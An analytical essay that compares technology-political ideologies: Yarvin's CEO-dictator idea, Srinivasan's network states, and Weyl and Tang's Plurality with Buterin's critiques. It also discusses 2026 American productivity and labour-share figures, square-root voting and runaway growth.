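On 4 September 2025 Weyl debated Yarvin in New York on whether a CEO dictator should rule the U.S. RadicalxChange's *Glen Weyl Debates Curtis Yarvin* (2025) justified the event on the grounds that Yarvin's ideas had reached some of the most powerful people in the world. The organiser's outline, Open to Debate's *Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?* (2025), presents Yarvin as defending efficiency and Weyl as defending the values that concentrated power would undermine. According to an unofficial summary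 on a web forum, *USA: Should it become a Monarchy?*, Yarvin argued that the iPhone came from two monarchies, Apple and China, and that the government of California could never have made one. Weyl, who works at Microsoft, reportedly replied that the company's value had grown about twentyfold under a chief executive who spread decisions more widely. He also cited research finding that countries that become democracies end up with incomes about 20 per cent higher.

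The political scientist Drezner makes a better objection to the iPhone argument in *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?*, which is that Yarvin counts only the companies that succeeded, while most start-ups are gone within ten years. A market can tolerate that many failures because customers buy elsewhere and employees find other jobs. When a state fails, its people can lose everything they have. The same objection weakens Yarvin's favourite cases. Weyl conceded in the debate that El Salvador had become safer under Nayib Bukele, and an average gain of 20 per cent for democracies is compatible with some well-run autocracies. Yarvin has more trouble explaining what people could do about a bad ruler. By the forum's account, he called the rule of law outdated, because judges who can overrule a sovereign create a second power within the state. The subjects of a bad chief executive would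 then have no vote or court to turn to, and in a country the size of the United States they could not easily leave.

### Srinivasan's network states

Srinivasan also centres his argument on exit, but he proposes new communities for people to join. *The Network State*, published online in July 2022, defines its subject as "a highly aligned online community" that can act collectively, crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually gains diplomatic recognition. A community would start online, organise as a "network union" and buy scattered properties to become a "network archipelago" before seeking recognition. The longer definition adds a founder, a cryptocurrency and a "social smart contract", which is an agreement in software that limits what the government may do.

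Each community forms around one moral idea. In The Network State's *The One Commandment*, Srinivasan gives examples for different stages. A guild that defends its members against online shaming needs no land. A sugar-free society, "Keto Kosher", needs buildings and perhaps small towns. A society that lets adults buy any medicine they want needs a government's consent, because it breaks existing law. He recommends a single commandment because volunteers can test one change, but nobody can safely redesign a whole society. He also thinks other societies reform peacefully when they see successful examples, as Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan helped persuade Deng Xiaoping to adopt capitalism in China.

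In 2022 Buterin called this an attempt at an ideological successor to libertarianism. Srinivasan accepts that people make sacrifices for a community but not for a product, and cites a historian's observation that America's religious colonies succeeded more often than its commercial ones.

The main reply from Weyl's side is *We need network societies, not network states*, by Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter. (Anne-Marie Slaughter heads the think tank New America.) They accept exit as a necessary right but object that it requires somewhere to go. Srinivasan could answer that he proposes to build such places, but they would help only the people they admitted. Buterin notes in his review that dozens of countries compete for skilled professionals, while most of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, cannot get into a rich country. People who leave also depend on others staying. Buterin quotes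 the commentator Noah Smith, who wrote after Russia invaded Ukraine that if the United States collapsed, people who had moved to Singapore or Estonia would soon be under Chinese or Russian rule.

Siddarth and colleagues' second objection is that exit would be asymmetric. New members would place assets in escrow when they signed the social contract, and the founder's officials would have the technical power to freeze them. Suppose the nurse joined with $60,000 in escrow and expected to lose it if she left on bad terms. The founder could then impose up to $60,000 worth of harm on her before she would be better off leaving. According to Siddarth and colleagues, Srinivasan replies that existing states can already watch people and freeze their accounts. That is true, but he offers network states as an escape from such powers. A contract that guaranteed departing members their assets within a week,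 enforced by an outside arbitrator, would remove most of the difficulty, but it would also weaken the founder's hold over members.

Buterin also worries that Srinivasan's definition requires a founder, but Srinivasan gives no plan for sharing power once the community grows. Buterin contrasts this with Próspera, a private city in Honduras whose charter lets a simple majority change anything, including who runs the city, once it has 100,000 residents. He would prefer residents to gain influence gradually, without having to choose between accepting the management and removing it.

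Third, Siddarth and colleagues argue that one commandment cannot hold people who have many loyalties. Few would put a sugar-free diet above their work, relatives and climate, and those who did might make difficult neighbours. The historical communities that people did uproot themselves for, such as Mormon Utah, rested on far deeper commitments. This argument is persuasive about states with territory, but it goes too far in ruling out all religious believers as possible citizens. Srinivasan explicitly allows a community to adopt an old religious code, in whole or in part. The objection also doesn't apply to his online unions. The nurse could join the guild against online shaming and keep her parish, her trade union and her river, so a network union might be another of the overlapping circles that pluralists want people to have.

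Siddarth and colleagues propose "network societies" instead, in which people belong to many communities at once and new tools help those communities govern themselves and cooperate. They mention large-scale consultation of the kind Taiwan has tried, and funds that match individual donations according to how broad and varied a project's support is. Such funds could pay for public goods that cross borders. But they say much less than Srinivasan about who would have the authority to settle disputes.

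Both sympathetic and hostile reviewers have found the same gap in Srinivasan's plan. The economist Kling, who admires the book, asks in *Balaji-land* how his own house in Maryland could join a network state when his neighbours would still expect him to pay for the roads and the playground. He concludes that a network state is only an international club unless each existing government agrees to release its residents from taxes and laws. Karpf, a hostile reviewer, asks in *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon* who would run the fire service and clean the houses, and whether the cleaners would have rights.

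The projects so far look more like Kling's club than like states. Afropolitan, in which Srinivasan invested, gathered 200,000 people online in less than six months in 2020, according to its co-founder, but the later stages are much harder. Srinivasan's own Network School occupies a site in Forest City, a development in Malaysia near Singapore. Wikipedia's 2026 account, based on Bloomberg, mentions plans for a permanent campus for thousands of technologists and further sites in Miami, Dubai and Tokyo. The school may become an archipelago in Srinivasan's sense. A local investment official has welcomed the energy it brought, but that is far from recognising it as a country.

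### Separate cities or shared rules

Libertarians have a serious answer to the charge that they neglect diversity, and Buterin's essay on *Plurality* cites three versions of it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued for a minimal state that prevents violence and leaves people to form whatever communities they like. The economist Robin Hanson wants a "deep multiculturalism" that tolerates disagreement about sex, work, marriage and children as well as differences in food and clothes. He thinks governments threaten it by promoting a shared culture. Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" imagines communities that can each ban what they find harmful without imposing the ban on everyone else.

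Buterin thinks *Plurality* adds two things. Weyl and Tang want institutions that help different groups gain from one another, whereas libertarians are content if the groups coexist. Weyl and Tang also want to protect the diversity within each person, since one person may belong to several groups that disagree.

Buterin's example is lab-grown meat, which Florida banned in 2024. He regards the ban as the opposite of freedom, but he takes seriously one argument for it, that once a new product becomes normal, society reorganises around it and life gets harder for those who refuse it. Digital payments have had this effect in Sweden, where even the central bank worries about whether people can still use cash. The right to refuse a product may therefore not be enough on its own.

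Srinivasan, as Buterin reads him, would let each side have its own city. Weyl and Tang would look for rules that let people eat either kind of meat and still share everything else. If the nurse prefers lab-grown meat and most of her parish does not, separate cities make her choose between her diet and her parish. Under shared rules, shops would label both products, the hospital kitchen might serve both, and the city could guarantee a supply of ordinary meat if it became scarce. Somebody would have to decide on that guarantee and pay for it, so shared rules bring back the politics that separate cities were meant to avoid. Shared rules also disappoint people who think nobody should kill animals, but separate cities would hardly satisfy them either, because animals would still be slaughtered in the other city.

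The pluralist answer works for diet because people can decide what to eat meal by meal, but other ways of life need a place of their own. Srinivasan imagines a town that turns off the internet from nine at night until nine in the morning, and one street cannot be both online and offline. Even for diet, Buterin admits he would like to live somewhere like Keto Kosher, because healthy habits are easier when everyone around shares them. He also points to a middle course in software, which he calls "granular" exit. The Taiwanese scam-warning app Message Checker lets people switch separate filters on and off, so they can reject one rule without giving up the rest of the protection.

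Tang's "fork and merge" applies a similar idea to government. In software, forking a program means copying it and developing the copy differently, and merging means bringing the changes back into the original. Taiwan's civic hackers built alternative versions of official websites, which visitors could reach by changing an "o" in the address to a zero. One version let people discuss individual items in the budget. Some versions became so popular that ministries adopted their code for the official sites.

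Tang differs less from Srinivasan than Buterin's account suggests, because Srinivasan also writes of merging the good changes from successful experiments and discarding the bad ones. They differ mainly in where the changes end up. Srinivasan expects them to accumulate in a new society to which people can migrate, with older states perhaps copying them later, while Tang brings them back to the institution that people already share, so those who cannot move benefit too. However, if a ministry refuses to adopt the changes, the hackers have a better website but cannot change the budget, and some may reasonably decide to leave.

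## Do the three categories hold up?

### Fifty years of slow growth and rising inequality

In the *Plurality* chapter *A Widening Gulf*, Weyl and Tang also argue that synthetic technocracy has dominated technology for half a century while corporate libertarianism has dominated policy, and that the combination helped to slow growth and widen inequality in rich democracies. If this argument is right, the categories describe forces that have shaped whole economies as well as differences of opinion.

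Their evidence on growth is the economist Robert Gordon's series for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the United States, TFP grew about twice as fast from the 1920s to the 1970s, which they call the "Golden Age", as before or since. Compounded over fifty years, TFP growth of 2 per cent a year would let the same labour and capital produce about 2.7 times as much, compared with about 1.6 times at 1 per cent.

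Weyl and Tang rely on Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman for income data. During the Golden Age, incomes grew at much the same rate for nearly everyone and more slowly at the very top. Afterwards, the richest gained most, and only the top 1 per cent's incomes grew faster than the Golden Age average.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo link technology to inequality by distinguishing displacement, in which machines take over people's tasks, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people. At the Chicago nurse's hospital, billing software that replaces clerks is an example of displacement, and remote heart monitors that need a nurse to interpret the readings are an example of reinstatement. In the Golden Age the two roughly balanced, and workers' share of income held steady. Since then displacement has sped up slightly and reinstatement has fallen sharply, so productivity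 has grown more slowly and workers' share of income has fallen.

On this account, most of the change comes from a slowdown in the creation of new tasks. An ideology devoted to replacing people should have increased displacement much more than that. Weyl and Tang could answer that automation takes money and talent away from inventing new kinds of work, but this is harder to accept because they also grant that the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone fit neither ideology, since all three extended what people could do and connected them to one another. One would expect such technologies to create new tasks, yet they spread in the same decades that new tasks were becoming scarcer.

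The dates also fit poorly. Growth slowed in the 1970s, but Weyl and Tang describe intense excitement about AI in the 1980s and put the peak of corporate libertarianism in the 1990s. Gordon's series also shows slow TFP growth before the 1920s, when neither ideology existed, so the mid-century boom may need explaining rather than the slowdown.

The geography doesn't help much either. Weyl and Tang say the slowdown was sharper in Europe than in the United States, although most European governments embraced free markets less fully. They name South Korea and Taiwan as exceptions, but Weyl's 2022 essay had listed South Korea as a model of synthetic technocracy and Taiwan as a model of digital democracy, so the exceptions favour neither. Countries tend to grow fast while they catch up with the richest and slow down once they have, which may explain most of this without any ideology.

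Weyl and Tang mention other possible causes, including market power, weaker unions and the difficulty of inventing things when so much already exists. They barely argue the case about free-market policy and refer readers to other books, one of them Weyl's own. Their best evidence for it is that most rich democracies have let public spending on research fall as a share of the economy. The charge is more convincing about inequality, which rose especially in the United States, than about growth. But even on inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured automation, and a manager in 1985 could have bought robots to cut the wage bill without having any opinion about AGI.

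### American figures for 2026

Recent data appear to weaken the stagnation half of the charge and strengthen the inequality half. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide, and the rates for the previous two quarters were 0.8 and 1.4 per cent. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent over the full year, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, also gives 2.1 per cent as the average annual rise both since late 2019 and since 1947. The average from 2007 to 2019 was only 1.5 per cent.

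So American productivity growth has recovered from its recent slump to its long-run average, which includes both the Golden Age and the slow decades after it. But these figures measure output per hour, while Gordon's measure TFP. Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, and companies have lately bought a lot of equipment for AI. The bureau lists many other influences, including management and how fully firms use their capacity, so we can't tell from the total how much AI contributed.

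Workers' share of business income has moved further. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts its peak at 66.2 per cent in late 1960, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Roughly four fifths of the fall has come since 2000, though Weyl and Tang date the decline from the 1970s or 1980s.

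Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower number because it uses the Commerce Department's measure, which compares employees' pay and benefits with all income in the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government, charities and farms, and adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn by their own labour. The lower number therefore does not mean that workers lost three percentage points in three months. On the Commerce Department's measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

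The latest fall in workers' share happened because prices rose faster than labour costs. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to mid-2026, American businesses' labour costs per unit rose by 1.4 per cent and their prices by 4.7 per cent, which cut workers' share by about 3 per cent of its previous level. Productivity grew at an ordinary pace, and pay failed to keep up. Automation may have weakened workers' bargaining position, but greater power over prices, or a boom in a few very profitable industries, would produce the same numbers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs of AI replacing younger workers in some sectors (Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026)).

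Synthetic technocrats can also use these figures, because a shrinking share for workers strengthens their argument for a basic income as much as the complaint against them.

### People who are hard to place

Weyl and Tang write that Elon Musk was among the advocates of AGI "until recently," but they don't say what changed. He had fallen out with OpenAI and moved to the right, but his forecast for AI changed less, and in 2023 he founded xAI, another company working on advanced AI.

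Marc Andreessen is harder to classify. Weyl's essay named him and his venture capital firm under corporate libertarianism, but the firm invests heavily in both cryptocurrency and AI. He shares the synthetic technocrats' enthusiasm for AI but doesn't want the redistribution or controls they favor. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" calls for faster progress in AI and rejects a basic income.

Weyl anticipated some of this when he wrote that most people would fall somewhere between the three groups. That describes someone mildly attracted to two of them, but not Andreessen, who fully supports both technologies and rejects half of the synthetic technocrats' politics. Each category ties a technology to a political programme, but people can support the technology without the programme. Andreessen combines AI with free markets. Buterin combines cryptography with public goods, and Weyl's essay counted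 one of his articles among the canonical texts of digital democracy. Scott Alexander's five questions divided "technocracy" into separate parts in much the same way. The essay presents him as a leading synthetic technocrat, yet Buterin cites his "Archipelago" as a version of the libertarian ideal.

The essay's political examples have become less convincing. Weyl put J. D. Vance and Josh Hawley closest to corporate libertarianism, and Marco Rubio and Elizabeth Warren closest to digital democracy. In January 2025 Vance and Rubio joined the same administration, as vice-president and secretary of state. Hawley was already an awkward example by 2024, when *Plurality* used him to illustrate politicians who attack the technology industry. Vance's placement probably reflects his ties to Peter Thiel more than any belief that cryptography will replace the state. But Weyl offered these names only as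 the nearest matches, so they are weaker evidence against the classification than Andreessen is.

### Srinivasan's rival map

Balaji Srinivasan also divides the world into three. In Buterin's summary of *The Network State*, the three poles are the Chinese Communist Party; the centre-left elites of the English-speaking countries, represented by the New York Times; and right-leaning individualists, represented by Bitcoin. Unlike Weyl and Tang, who classify visions of the future, Srinivasan classifies groups that have power or influence now.

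| | Weyl and Tang | Srinivasan |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Synthetic technocracy | A pole of its own |
| Bitcoin's supporters | Corporate libertarianism | A pole of their own |
| The New York Times | No obvious place | A pole of its own |
| OpenAI | Synthetic technocracy | No obvious place |
| Taiwan's digital reforms | Digital democracy | No obvious place |

Weyl and Tang put Sam Altman and the Chinese government in the same category, although only Altman answers to courts and an elected legislature. For anyone worried about concentrated power, that difference may matter more than a shared belief in AGI. Weyl and Tang also leave out the ordinary representative democracy that most of their readers live under. Srinivasan's map includes that system's elites but treats them as one bloc, which makes it hard to see how a democracy might reform itself from within. The map also has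 no obvious place for companies whose influence comes from AI.

Each map also favours its author's own position. A reader who distrusts both the New York Times and the Chinese Communist Party is left with Bitcoin, the pole nearest to Srinivasan's network states, while a reader who fears both central planning and unregulated markets is left with digital democracy.

### Buterin's assessment of Plurality

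Buterin reviewed the book in August 2024 in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*. He is a friendly critic who contributed a passage to the book, discussed the review with Weyl and Tang, and invented the square-root funding rule with Weyl and Zoe Hitzig.

Weyl thinks only Plurality can avoid stagnation as well as the conflict and central control on either side of the narrow corridor. In his view, "old-world democracy" risks stagnating, which would leave it unable to compete with corporate libertarianism and synthetic technocracy. Adding this danger brings existing democracy back into the comparison and explains why Weyl and Tang don't simply defend it.

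Buterin doubts that Plurality is a single position. Someone may think that voting rules should take account of connections between voters and still believe that great works of art come from one person's vision. He finds this normal, since nineteenth-century liberalism also combined democracy and markets, and plenty of people like only one of them. He recommends Plurality as a source of ideas that people can add to their existing political views. This supports the ideas but counts against the classification, because a set of ideas that people of any politics can adopt piece by piece is not an ideology in the sense that the other two are.

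Buterin also finds the book's technological ambitions modest. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10 per cent and the growth rate by a percentage point through better workplaces, and to lengthen lives by two decades. Buterin considers these goals ambitious for a ten-year period, but he wants a future thousands of times better than the present. One extra percentage point of growth, sustained for fifty years, would leave an economy about 60 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. The goals look small only compared with what synthetic technocrats expect from AGI, so the criticism has become stronger as AI has advanced.

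### Counting votes that move together

The book's voting rule uses square roots in a different way from the funding rule. Suppose 10,000 people vote yes or no independently, as if by coin toss. Most of their votes cancel out, and the typical margin is about 100, the square root of 10,000. One person with 10,000 votes moves the result by 10,000. A bloc that gets votes in proportion to its size therefore has far more than its share of influence. Weyl and Tang would count independent votes in full but count *N* votes that move together as only √*N*, so a bloc of 10,000 would count as 100.

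Somebody then has to decide who belongs to a bloc, and members have a reason to hide their ties, as with the funding rule. Buterin's solution is to have everyone vote on several issues and to infer the blocs from the votes. Each pair of voters gets one vote, which is split among the issues they agree on. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes on an issue and David and Eve vote no. David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their whole vote goes to "no". Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, so each of their pairs spreads its vote thinly. Buterin gives their total as 11/12, which is what they would contribute if, for instance, the pairs agreed on three, three and four issues (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4). "No" wins by 1 to 11/12, although three of the five voters chose "yes".

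Many democrats will find that result hard to accept, and pluralists have a particular reason to. Members of the nurse's union vote alike on many issues because they share interests and have talked them over. Pluralism values groups for their own sake, yet it would give people less weight when they act as a group.

People also agree because they have seen the same facts. If the nurse and 99 colleagues watch infections spread on a ward and all vote to close it, the square-root rule could cut their hundred votes to ten. Buterin makes a related criticism, that the book hardly distinguishes better ideas from worse ones and focuses only on gaining more benefit from combining different perspectives. He suggests adding prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and lose money when they are wrong. Because a million dollars from one person counts the same in an ordinary market as a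 dollar each from a million people, he would give everyone a subsidy to bet with. Such a market could help the hospital judge whether closing the ward would reduce infections, but it could not settle what the union and the parish owe the patients who would have to travel further.

People who accept the principle can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Buterin asks whether billionaires add variety to a world of similar nation states, or whether more active states would add variety to a world of like-minded billionaires. He expects people to answer according to how they already feel about each. Measuring variety would not help much, because the result depends on which issues are included. Billionaires may seem to agree on taxation but differ widely on space travel or medicine. A corporate libertarian could therefore defend private fortunes on pluralist grounds.

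### When the leader keeps pulling ahead

Buterin also raises a problem about growth that affects any plan to keep power spread among many groups. Suppose two groups start at 100 and 110. If each grows in proportion to its size, the larger will always be 1.1 times the size of the smaller, however big both become. If each instead grows in proportion to the square of its size, that ratio keeps rising.

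| Leader | Other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 220 | 183 | 1.2 |
| 1,100 | 550 | 2 |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Without limit | Approaches 1,100 | Without limit |

The last row follows from the formula for squared growth. A group that starts at size *s* has size 1/(1/*s* − *kt*) at time *t*, where *k* is the growth constant. The leader's size becomes infinite when *kt* reaches 1/110, and the other group's size is then 1/(1/100 − 1/110), which is 1,100. Nothing real grows to infinity, but the gap opens long before any physical limit has to apply. This kind of growth is worth taking seriously because AI models can help to build their successors.

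Buterin admits that pluralism has lost this contest before. In the eighteenth century, extended families and trade guilds divided up much of social life, and the Industrial Revolution displaced them. He replies that Plurality has tools the guilds lacked. People who build something very powerful would own only part of it, and democratic funding of public goods would spread the benefits of growth.

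The arithmetic supports him if the sharing is large enough. Suppose each group puts half of every gain into a fund that is then split equally between them. If the groups start at 110 and 100, squared growth produces gains in the ratio 121 to 100. The fund collects 110.5 and gives each group 55.25, so the leader gains 115.75 in total and the other gains 105.25. The ratio of those gains is about 1.1, the same as the ratio of the groups' sizes, so the leader stops pulling away. If the fund took only a quarter, the gap would widen until the leader was nearly six times as large.

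The politics are harder, because someone has to start making the leader pay while the leader is still weak enough to compel. A national government might manage that with a company, but no comparable authority has power over rival countries. Making the leader pay also brings Buterin close to the synthetic technocrats. Unlike them, he would share ownership as well as income and let the public direct some of the spending, which would give the nurse more influence than a monthly payment does.

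In a later essay, from December 2025, Buterin proposed adversarial interoperability, a remedy that needs less cooperation from the leader. It means building products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes his concern about excessive power in the hands of states, corporations or an uncontrolled civil society. The strategy could let users of a large social network move to a small one and stay connected to their friends, but it would do much less about a lead based on chips or data nobody else can obtain.
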